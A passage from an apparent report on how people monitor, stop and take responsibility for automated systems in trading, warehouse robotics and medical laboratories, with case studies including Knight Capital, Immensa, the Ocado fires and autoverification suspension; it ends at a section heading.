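The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A laboratory technologist faces the same problem, because releasing a result may take one click, while questioning it means a repeat test or a phone call.

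People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. This was a short survey task, so it shows little about how trust develops over months on the job.

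### Laboratory staff against a model

The clearest comparison between people and software in the three fields comes from a study of swapped blood samples. *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021) simulated swaps in results for blood salts, urea and creatinine. Laboratory staff checked 500 sets of results for swaps by comparing each patient's current results with those from the previous week, and were right 77.8% of the time. The best model was right 92.1% of the time, and even a simple decision tree was right 86.5% of the time.

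Some people do better than these averages suggest. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes an experiment in which a model looked for mismatches between two blood-sugar measurements. The model outperformed seven of the 11 laboratory experts but not the other four.

Staff who see a model's predictions can do worse than the model alone. *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021) gave staff 510 sets of results along with a model's predictions and let them make the final decision. They caught 73.7% of the swaps and correctly passed 88.6% of the good samples, while the model alone caught 90.6% and passed 94.5%. Staff must have overruled many correct warnings and flagged good samples that the model would have passed.

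Half of the samples in this experiment were swapped. If the same rates applied to 100,000 samples with 100 swaps, the outcomes would be roughly:

| | Swaps caught | Swaps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91 | 9 | 5,500 |
| Staff supervising the model | 74 | 26 | 11,400 |

In practice, staff who rarely saw a swap would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more swaps. They could also phone the ward or order a blood group test, which the experiment didn't test. It might therefore make sense to have the model flag suspicious samples and staff investigate them, rather than ask staff to judge the same numbers again.

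### Supervising a robot

A robot that stops is easy to notice, but the person watching also has to decide when to help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some experience with robots or AI, and five were experts. Everyone saw the same recordings of four missions and could step in once per mission by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see whether the instruction had helped.

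Novices stepped in earliest, often before the robot had definitely failed. Experts waited longer because they knew it might recover by itself. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from experts or the intermediate group than it did alone, but there was no significant difference after help from novices. Novices were still the most confident, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Eight participants didn't provide ratings.

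In one mission, the robot didn't get stuck until late, and then it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. A moving robot appears to be working properly even when it is going the wrong way. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, but it can do so only if its software detects the problem.

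Five experts are too few for a precise estimate, and participants knew they were looking for problems. None of the experiments described here took place on a working warehouse floor or trading desk, so their percentages are at best a rough guide to either. Zhou and colleagues also point out that designers lack evidence on how a robot should behave to attract or hold an operator's attention.

### A warning that the software didn't recognise

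A silent failure is an error that triggers no alert, so even a perfectly attentive monitor can miss it.

The missed hold at Mayo Clinic, mentioned earlier, shows how this can happen. A new analyser detected burst red cells in a sample and sent a warning to the middleware. The middleware's rule checked for the message that the old analyser used, so it didn't match the new one, and the middleware released a result that it should have held. Nothing had broken down, and the screen looked the same as it would for a good sample.

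Titus doesn't report how many wrong results the laboratory released or how long the fault lasted before a technologist noticed it, so we can't tell whether the technologist caught it quickly or only by luck.

Mayo had good reasons to expect no trouble, because the new analyser and its data were similar to the old ones and the supplier provided plenty of support. Block, the laboratory's co-director, said this had created a false sense of security. The laboratory was also replacing its equipment in stages, which complicated the project.

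Mayo's main remedy was better testing, but setting the middleware to hold every result that came with an unfamiliar message could also help. A change of wording would then fill the technologists' queue within minutes, which would be annoying, but somebody would notice. Bainbridge made the same general point in 1983, writing that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

### Immensa's wrong negatives

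A much larger silent failure happened in England in 2021, when a laboratory in Wolverhampton reported many people infected with covid-19 as negative. Immensa, a private company, tested swabs there under a contract with NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing service. Laboratory staff had set the wrong thresholds for how much virus counted as a positive result. The false negatives looked the same as correct ones.

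The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which absorbed Test and Trace during the incident, investigated its own role in the failure. Its *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* found that the laboratory ran 417,000 tests between 2 September and 12 October and reported about 9,000 positives, when UKHSA would have expected 52,000. UKHSA later estimated that about 39,000 people had received a false negative result. The BBC's *Immensa lab errors may have led to 23 Covid-19 deaths* reported that these errors may have caused 23 extra deaths.

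People outside the laboratory noticed the failure first. Members of the public were testing positive on a quick test, then negative on the more accurate PCR test meant to confirm the result.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Public health staff log the first report, from Bristol |
| 13 September | A council reports a similar problem in Swindon, and many more reports follow |
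| 22 September | Test and Trace registers an incident, and a local team suggests that Immensa may be the cause |
| 30 September | Local staff raise the same suspicion again |
| 7 October | An analysis shows that the conflicting results are concentrated in the South West |
| 11 October | Staff trace the barcodes of conflicting tests to Immensa |
| 12 October | UKHSA stops testing at the laboratory |

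The decision to stop came 34 days after the first report. Most of those investigating assumed the quick tests were wrong. An internal review later described a "steadfast assumption" that the problem "could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests". This resembles automation bias, except that a whole organisation trusted a type of test, rather than one person trusting a screen.

A daily email already contained the evidence, listing each laboratory's share of positive results alongside its processing times and the share of tests that produced no result. The team that sent it wasn't actively monitoring the share of positive results, because that share varied with where the samples came from. A workplace screening site, for instance, normally has fewer infected people than a drive-in centre for people with symptoms.

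That is a fair reason for caution but doesn't fully explain the delay. UKHSA's expected total implies that about 12.5% of tests should have been positive, but Immensa reported less than 1% on most days. With about 10,000 tests a day, chance alone would usually move the figure by only about a third of a percentage point. Local staff had also seen that the share of positives at one test site, in Weston-super-Mare, dropped after its samples started going to Immensa. Comparing results from the same site avoided much of the problem with mixed sources.

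Immensa's share of positives rose as high as 18.9% in late September before falling again, and such a large swing was itself a reason to investigate. But the team handling the reports wasn't using this data, and the team responsible for laboratories didn't join the discussions about the cause until about 7 October. Test and Trace's incident centre typically logged 8,000 issues a month, so a few reports from Bristol and Swindon were easy to overlook.

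UKHSA concluded that no single improvement in its contracts or monitoring could have prevented Immensa's mistake, but that using the positivity data could have revealed it earlier. The errors averaged about 950 a day. If they were spread evenly, stopping on 22 September would have avoided about half of them.

### Diabetes tests that were slightly too high

A fault can be even harder to notice if it changes each result only a little. MHRA's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), an alert from the UK medicines and medical devices regulator, describes analysers that gave too-high results for HbA1c, a test of long-term blood sugar. Some patients were wrongly diagnosed with diabetes or pre-diabetes.

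In the UK, the usual threshold for diabetes is 48 millimoles per mole. If an analyser adds 2 to a true value of 47, the patient crosses the threshold, but 49 is an ordinary result. A limit check would not flag it, and a delta check probably wouldn't either, because a change of 2 from last year could easily be real.

Comparisons between groups of results revealed the bias. Hospitals noticed differences between analysers and in patients' results over time, and external quality schemes found that some machines read too high on the schemes' test samples. The MHRA says the first reports came in April 2024. A year later, after three safety notices from the manufacturer, evidence still suggested that the problem might be continuing in some laboratories.

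The BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reports that 16 hospital trusts used the analysers. NHS England found 10,000 more diagnoses of type 2 diabetes in 2024 than expected, an excess of 4%. The analysers may not have caused all of the extra diagnoses, but the excess shows how much a small bias could matter before any individual patient had reason to complain.

### Keeping the monitor alert

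The simplest remedy for fading attention is a break. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. Breaks don't need to be long. In a 1958 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

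Rotating people between jobs gives them a rest but creates handovers. The person taking over needs time to learn what the process has been doing, which is why the operators Bainbridge described came in early. At Citigroup, the covering desk had taken over only eight minutes before the mistaken order produced its first warnings. An overlap of 10 or 15 minutes would take some staff time but would let the new person ask what is normal that day.

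Another option is to plant test faults that the supervisor knows about in the work. In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2% to 36%. People caught a larger share of the targets when targets were common, but they also raised more false alarms. In other experiments, people who had practised with frequent signals still did better after signals became rare. These results support using many test faults in training and at least a few in daily work.

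Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A supervisor can avoid this by adding test cases that don't disturb the real process. For example, a laboratory can run one of the wet tests described earlier with a haemolysed sample, without telling the technologist on duty. The test reveals a silent failure if the software doesn't hold the sample, or a different problem if the technologist releases it after the software holds it.

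Seeding also measures how reliably staff notice faults, which few other methods can do. If staff catch 40 of 50 test faults, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The main risk is that staff learn to recognise the test faults, so these should resemble real ones as closely as possible.

To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Laboratories could easily have technologists verify ordinary results themselves for an hour. A high-speed trading desk would have to replay past trading days instead. Bainbridge based the proposal on reasoning rather than a trial. It has some support from a 1981 experiment, in which several hundred practice rounds made detection almost automatic, and performance then stayed steady throughout a session. Simulators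 can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general ways of finding a fault's cause.

Alert design can make a fault easier to notice and wrong advice easier to reject. People detect a signal better when they can both see and hear it, and visual signals are easier to notice the longer they last, up to about four seconds. But adding sounds and flashing lights to every alert would make the important ones harder to find. Staff also have to know which messages need a response, as the unread emails at Knight Capital in 2012 showed.

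*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which asking people to decide before they saw software's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Explanations help mainly when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem, and they can make people trust a wrong answer more. For a doubtful potassium result, showing the haemolysis index would probably be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because the technologist can check one number at a glance.

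### Checking results that raised no alarm

Better attention can't help with results that nobody looks at. To find silent failures, someone has to examine a random sample of the cases that the software released. If a fraction p of those cases is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 9.6% of Immensa's negative results were wrong. If Test and Trace had sent 30 randomly chosen negatives to another laboratory, and that laboratory had recognised every error, there would have been about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample of 100 would typically have contained nine or ten errors, which would have been hard to dismiss as chance. The second laboratory would have needed its own thresholds, since repeating the test with Immensa's settings would have reproduced the mistake.

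Random review is much less effective when errors are rare. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 results for a 95% chance of finding an error. The hospital that tested its 110 most suspicious blood samples found 12 swaps, while 110 random samples would probably have contained none. But the model that selected those samples could detect only the kind of error it was trained to find, whereas a random sample can also reveal unexpected faults.

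UKHSA recommended a broader set of measurements for outside laboratories, with preset triggers for a detailed investigation. It says in a separate document, UKHSA (2022), that it has changed its systems since the incident to detect similar errors earlier. It also recommended recording and thoroughly investigating concerns from staff and outside experts. Public Health Wales had questioned Immensa's results in February and March 2021, when the laboratory was reporting unusually many positives. Test and Trace asked Immensa for an explanation and passed the company's answer to Wales without further analysis.

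## Stopping the system and working without it

A person who suspects a fault has to decide whether to stop the system, then keep it from doing more harm and find another way to do the work. Any of these steps can fail on its own. Test and Trace took 34 days to decide to stop testing at Immensa. Citigroup's trader decided to stop within minutes of seeing the wrong position, but needed several attempts to cancel the basket.

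The three fields differ most in what counts as a safe state. A stationary warehouse robot can't run into anyone, but a trading firm that has cancelled its orders still owns whatever it has bought, and doctors are still waiting for results when a laboratory stops releasing them.

### What a kill switch cancels

Article 12 of the EU's rules for algorithmic trading firms requires each firm to have a kill switch, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including clients' orders, at any or all of the venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. The UK has kept these requirements in *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

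That record lets a monitor stop one program without stopping the others. If the firm's own trading program starts buying wildly while the pension fund's purchase is running normally, she can cancel the firm's orders and let the fund's continue.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the regulator's answer to a question about Article 12, allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and written procedures that suits its systems, instead of a single switch. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset of them. A firm that needs each of three desks to agree before withdrawing their orders would probably fail this test.

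Cancelling orders doesn't necessarily stop the program that sent them, and an algorithm that is still running may replace them. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, used a broader definition of a kill switch in its *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012), under which the switch also disables the platform's ability to trade. FIA adds that the switch can sit at the exchange, which would help if the firm's own computers stopped responding.

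### What it leaves behind

A kill switch can't undo completed trades. Suppose a program buys 50,000 shares at €20 and is about to sell index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, to limit the firm's loss if prices fall generally. If the person monitoring the program uses the kill switch between the purchase and the sale, the firm has €1 million of shares and no protection. A 2% fall in their price would cost it €20,000. The switch may itself have cancelled the order to sell the futures, so a firm might want its kill switch to leave such protective orders in place.

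When a large firm that continuously offers to buy and sell withdraws, other traders are also affected, because they have fewer offers to choose from and may get worse prices. ESMA therefore suggests that a firm with a single top-level button should have gradual procedures to limit disorder in the market. This is hard to reconcile with cancelling "immediately", but a firm could cut off the faulty program at once and withdraw its other orders over a few minutes.

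If the algorithm had bought 120,000 of the 200,000 shares when it was stopped, the pension fund would still want the remaining 80,000. The broker could give the rest of the order to a different algorithm or have a trader buy the shares by hand. At 300 shares an order, she would need 267 orders, so she would probably use fewer, larger ones and accept more market impact. A high-speed firm has no such fallback, so it can only stop and then find a way to sell the shares it still holds.

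### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares that year, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that its staff could see but did not stop for 45 minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the failure in its enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a router that split parent orders into child orders. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a scheme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code for it. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares a parent order had bought or sold, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.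 Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. These emails were the first signs of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

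Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the flag set, and Power Peg turned them into millions of child orders. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight's cap on prices didn't cover these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the software couldn't match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the large ones came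 from.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural first step when trouble starts on the day of a change. But orders were still arriving with the flag set, and those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they developed the same fault as the eighth.

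By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold shares it didn't own) about $3.15 billion in another 74. It lost roughly $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and prices moved by more than 10%.

A switch that only cancelled waiting orders would have done little good, because the router would have sent more, so Knight needed to disconnect the router. It handled 1% or more of US share trading, and disconnecting it might have interrupted about a tenth of Knight's business. If staff had disconnected it after five minutes, the unwanted positions would have been about $740 million, assuming they grew at the average pace, instead of $6.65 billion. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies if they lost too much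 money.

### What carries over to learned software

Knight's router ran fixed rules, but several of the lessons apply to any trading software. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would reveal that the software had bought 30,000 shares for a client who asked for 300, whether a rule or a learned model chose the trades. A position limit that blocks orders works equally well for both. A technician can also forget to copy a retrained model to one server, as Knight's technician did with the new code.

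Going back to an earlier version may be even riskier with a learned model. Suppose a firm starts recording volume in thousands of shares instead of single shares when it retrains its model. If it then restores the old model but not the old data format, the model will treat heavy trading as very light trading. A simple fixed schedule may be a safer fallback than last month's model if the firm has tested the schedule with its current data.

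The cause of bad trades can be harder to find in a learned model than it was at Knight, where investigators traced the loss to one server and a misplaced count. A learned model can make bad trades without any such defect, perhaps because the market no longer resembles its training data. Investigating that could take days, which strengthens the case for stopping the system first. Restarting is also harder to justify, because retraining may remove the error that staff saw but change the model's behavior in other ways.

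Knight's fault was so large that almost any sensible limit on the router's output would have caught it. Limits like that wouldn't catch the simulated learning traders described earlier, whose orders were slightly too small.

An incident can also contaminate a model's training data. A model later trained on prices from 1 August 2012 would have learned from movements that a software fault had partly caused. Firms would have to remove those data, but competitors might not know which stocks were affected.

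### Stopping and restarting a warehouse floor

A sensor triggers a protective stop, while a person usually triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The button may cut power to the motors at once or make the machine brake first and then cut power. Braking first is better for a robot carrying a tall pod, which might tip over if the wheels locked. The button stays down until someone releases it, and under EU machinery law releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one.

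Stopping a single zone disrupts less work than stopping the whole floor. Suppose a warehouse has ten stations that each handle 240 items an hour. Stopping the whole floor for 20 minutes leaves 800 items unhandled. Stopping a zone for the same time leaves 160 unhandled if it cuts off only two stations, though detours around the zone may cause delays elsewhere.

Restarting warehouse robots takes time. A robot may have rolled past its last recorded position, been pushed aside by a technician, or stopped halfway through lifting a pod. The old routes depended on each robot reaching a crossing at a particular time, so the software has to plan new ones. If all the robots then move at once, they may block each other, so it is probably better to release them in groups.

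People can't easily take over the robots' work. In a warehouse with pods, once the robots had stopped, people could walk in with a list and pick items slowly. Some newer storage systems leave no room for people, so the only practical fallback is another warehouse.

Stopping the robots in a warehouse prevents collisions but not all harm, because a robot can still catch fire while parked at a charger.

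### The Ocado fires

This happened on 5 February 2019 at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Andover, southern England, where robots drove across the top of two storage grids. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and six metres high. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the grids weren't designed for people to enter.

An electrical fault set a charging robot alight at 01:41. The automatic system that tested the air for smoke didn't detect the fire, and an engineer spotted it at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves instead of calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, and staff later turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When it was clear the fire was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the emergency number, about an hour after the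 fire started.

Firefighters fought the fire for four days but could not reach the middle of it, and the building was a total loss. The BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reported that Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs.

It isn't clear how much the late call and the sprinkler shut-off changed the outcome. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire February 2019* (2019), a follow-up two months later, again lists both as contributory factors but concludes that it is "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented". The review also examined Ocado's actions, but it drew this conclusion when judging the work of the fire service and its partners, taking the late call and the shut-off as given. The conclusion is therefore good evidence that firefighters couldn't have saved the building by the time they arrived, but weaker evidence that a call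 at 02:15 would have made no difference.

The second fire, at Erith in London, started on 16 July 2021 when three robots collided. About 800 people evacuated the building before firefighters arrived, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade received the call at 12:42 and had the fire under control by 02:17 the next morning. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that the sprinklers worked and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid.

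Ocado credits fire-protection measures, many of which it introduced after a 2019 safety review. That is plausible, but the fires also differed in other ways. The Erith fire broke out in the middle of the day with hundreds of people in the building, and it began with a collision instead of a charging fault.

Even this small fire was disruptive. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that Erith handled about 150,000 orders a week. Delivery staff were back at work there on 18 July, but the first orders from the grid didn't go out until the following week. Ocado sent some of the work to its other warehouses, which a company with a single site couldn't do.

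### Suspending autoverification

Laboratories can usually keep measuring samples when they suspend autoverification, the automatic release of results. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, requires them to have a procedure for "rapid suspension of autoverification" that staff can use when there is a problem with a test method, an analyser or the autoverification program (*Laboratory General Checklist*, 2016). CAP (2025) has since announced a newer edition of its checklists.

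The current international standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189:2022, also requires rapid suspension when necessary. According to NATA's *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, a laboratory must halt tests and withhold reports if patients could be harmed, and must specify who can authorise a restart.

*Autoverification Rapid Suspension Process* (2017), a procedure from FHS, a hospital group in Washington state, allows a technologist to suspend autoverification at the bench and tell a manager as soon as possible afterwards. The suspension can cover one test, one analyser or a whole group of analysers. The analyser also has an emergency stop, but that halts all processing, so it leaves nothing to review by hand.

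The technologist then runs samples to check that the software has stopped releasing results. The analyser, the middleware and the laboratory's record system each have their own settings, so she may have changed the wrong one. Autoverification stays off until a manager or the laboratory director allows it back on, and staff then test it again.

Under the 2016 checklist, a laboratory could have its software check that the latest control samples were acceptable, or have staff turn off autoverification by hand after a bad control result. The manual method is cheaper to set up, but it depends on staff remembering to do it, and they are more likely to forget when they are busy.

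### Returning to manual review

When the software stops releasing results, technologists need to know what it was checking. *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update* (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021) describes a new requirement that year for laboratories to keep a record of their current autoverification rules, detailed enough to be useful if the system fails. ISO 15189 also requires a plan for continuing work when automated reporting is down.

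A small laboratory may cope fairly well without autoverification. In its first three months, the thyroid system described in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* automatically passed 43,224 of 57,488 specimens. Without it, technologists would have had about four times as many to review, or roughly 620 a day. At 20 seconds each, that would take about three and a half hours a day.

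The same stop would overwhelm a laboratory as large as Mayo Clinic's. In the earlier example, with one result per second and 90% released automatically, the held results kept five or six people busy. Reviewing everything would take about 24 people. If only six were on duty, they would finish about a quarter of the results, and the queue would grow by roughly 2,700 an hour. They also might not have practised this kind of routine checking for years.

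Suspending only the faulty test is much easier. If one result in 11 is for potassium, reviewing every potassium result by hand would take fewer than two extra people. If the stop were wider, the laboratory would have to put urgent samples first. ISO 15189 requires it to have a procedure for telling doctors about delays, based on how much the delay matters to the patient.

### Recalling results

Suspending autoverification does not correct wrong results that doctors already have. ISO 15189 requires the laboratory to evaluate every patient result since the last control that passed. If a potassium control passed at 8 a.m. and the next one failed at noon, a laboratory that measures potassium 60 times an hour must evaluate 240 results.

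Staff can find when the fault started without repeating all 240 tests, provided it started suddenly and persisted. After repairing the analyser, they retest a sample from 10 a.m. If the new result matches the old one, the fault began later; otherwise it began earlier. Each retest halves the remaining period, so about eight are enough. The method works well for an error of 0.3 millimoles per litre, but a single retest can't reliably distinguish an error of 0.12 from ordinary variation.

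A doctor may already have acted on a wrong result, for example by treating a patient for high potassium, so correcting the record isn't enough. The Croatian laboratory society's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* call for withdrawing the wrong report immediately, informing the responsible doctor and, if possible, testing a new sample. The laboratory should also clearly label both the withdrawn and the corrected report, but when the patient has already been treated, this is much less important than calling the doctor.

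### The cost of stopping too soon

Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a trading program is faulty. A fault would lose €50,000 a minute, and she needs ten minutes to find out. Waiting makes sense only if

probability of a fault × loss per minute × minutes to find out < cost of stopping

The left side comes to €50,000. If stopping would cost €20,000 in missed trades, she should stop, even though nine out of ten such stops will prove unnecessary. If the firm criticises staff for every unnecessary stop, they will learn to wait before stopping the system.

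| | Trading | Warehouse robots | Medical laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost of a needless stop | Missed trades and unprotected positions | Late orders and idle workers | Late results and a long queue |
| Who bears it | The firm, its clients and sometimes other traders | The company and its customers | Patients, doctors and technologists |
| How to make it smaller | Stop one program | Stop one zone | Suspend one test |
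| Fallback | Another algorithm, another broker or a trader | Another site, or slow picking by hand | Review by technologists |

In trading, the cost of stopping is uncertain and can rise while the monitor hesitates. The loss from stopping a warehouse is easier to measure, since everyone can see how many items the shift has missed. That gives staff a reason to avoid stopping the floor for a minor problem, so it makes sense to have sensors trigger the stops that protect people. The choice is hardest in a laboratory when a fault affects many tests, because a late or wrong potassium result can harm a patient.

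Stopping a system should generally be easier than restarting it, because a premature restart can repeat the whole fault, while an unnecessary stop may delay work by a few minutes. At the Washington hospitals, a technologist can suspend autoverification but needs a manager's or director's permission to resume it.

Practice helps too, but a drill changes the system, and someone has to undo the change afterwards. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using artificial data. When trading began on Monday, one desk was still using those data to generate its prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved. It didn't broadly review what would stop wrong orders from its other systems, and ten months later the router failed.

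## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Knight Capital's technician didn't update one of eight servers, but the SEC's order doesn't name the technician. The chief executive had signed a certificate about the firm's risk controls five months earlier, but the firm bore the loss and paid the penalty. People use "responsible" for at least four different positions in such a case, and different people often hold them.

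Suppose a laboratory reports a potassium level of 5.4 for a patient whose true level is 4.2, and a doctor prescribes an unnecessary drug. A technologist was assigned to check the analyser that morning. The laboratory's director answers to the regulator for how the laboratory works. The hospital or its insurer may have to compensate the patient. Even so, perhaps nobody is morally to blame if the analyser drifted after its last control sample and nothing on the screen showed it.

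An employer can owe compensation for an employee's honest mistake without having done anything wrong, and a manager who ignores a warning may deserve blame even if, by luck, nobody gets hurt and no compensation is owed.

### Trading firms answer for their software

A trading firm that rents its software can't hand its legal duties to the supplier. ESMA considers a firm that uses someone else's algorithm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the EU's trading rules. Under the contract, the supplier can take on work such as testing or record-keeping and promise that the software meets the rules. If that promise is false, the firm may be able to recover money from the supplier, but the regulator will still act against the firm.

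More than one firm can have the duty. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm's algorithm executes it, both firms must comply. A broker that lets clients send orders directly to an exchange under its trading code must apply its own controls to those orders, whatever controls the clients have.

A small firm may struggle to check a supplier's learned model, and ESMA accepts that some firms lack direct control over the systems they use. The strict rule that a firm can't shift its duty to the supplier still seems reasonable, because the regulator may have no authority over the supplier, and a firm that could shift the duty would have less reason to ask questions. A firm can also put its own limits around a model it can't inspect.

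A company also remains responsible for the design of its trading system when another company in its banking group monitors the trading. Citigroup's German trading company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to the group's London company. After the $444 billion basket of May 2022, the German regulator fined the German company €12,975,000 (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

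### The people whose names are on the form

A firm can easily leave a duty unassigned, so regulators also want named people to be responsible. EU rules require a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new or substantially updated trading algorithm. Senior managers must also approve the firm's annual self-assessment.

In the UK, firms must certify at least once a year that the staff who approve trading algorithms, or decide whether they still comply with the rules, are fit to do so. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects the firms it supervises to identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading. If a firm breaks the rules in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it has to show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps.

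Regulators do hold individual managers responsible, though rarely. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the UK bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. He hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. The case shows that a manager can be personally answerable for outsourced software, although it didn't involve trading.

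The FCA can also ask a senior person for an attestation, a formal statement that the firm has fixed a problem or will fix it. It did so with two firms after its 2025 review of ten trading firms, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

US rules start with people who work more closely on the code. Since 2017, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has required registration for people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares. Their day-to-day supervisors must register too, and both groups must pass an exam for securities traders. A head trader who specifies a strategy and the lead developer who builds it would both have to register, while junior programmers on the team usually wouldn't. Whether retraining a model counts as a significant modification probably depends on how much its trading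 changes.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires the chief executive of a broker with direct market access to certify every year that the firm's risk controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but according to the SEC, it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, not that its controls complied. Nobody noticed this drafting mistake. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight complied.

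Better wording in the chief executive's certification wouldn't have prevented the router's malfunction. Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A chief executive can't inspect every server, so the value of the signature depends on the questions people asked beforehand.

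### Who was penalised

Companies received the penalties for both failures. Knight was the only respondent in the SEC's order, and it settled without admitting or denying the findings. Two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London company for its error, and the Swiss stock exchange's regulator imposed a smaller penalty (Insurance Journal, 2025).

| Failure | Regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | SEC | $12 million and a formal censure |
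| Citigroup, 2022 | FCA | £27,766,200 |
| Citigroup, 2022 | PRA | £33,880,000 |
| Citigroup, 2022 | BaFin | €12,975,000 |
| Citigroup, 2022 | SIX, Switzerland | 500,000 Swiss francs |

None of these decisions penalised the trader who typed the wrong number or the technician who missed the server. They don't show whether the firms disciplined either person, for example by withholding a bonus or dismissing them.

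The PRA called the trader's mistake the immediate cause but focused on the missing and badly set controls. It considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, an error with a large share order had cost the London company $2.7 million. The monitoring software had shown alerts without ranking them by size or urgency, and Citigroup recognised in its own review that the software needed to do so. The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reviews found, but four years after the 2018 error, a trader still faced 711 warnings in a single list.

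The penalties differed greatly relative to the firms' losses. Knight paid a penalty of less than 3% of the $460 million it had lost. Even after a 30% discount for settling early, Citigroup's two UK fines came to about $78 million, well above its $48 million trading loss.

None of this money compensated anyone. Investors who sold shares during those few minutes in May 2022 may have received poor prices, while those who bought did well. A fund that wanted compensation would have to bring its own claim, and might find it hard to prove how much of a price fall one bank's orders caused.

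### The laboratory director's signature

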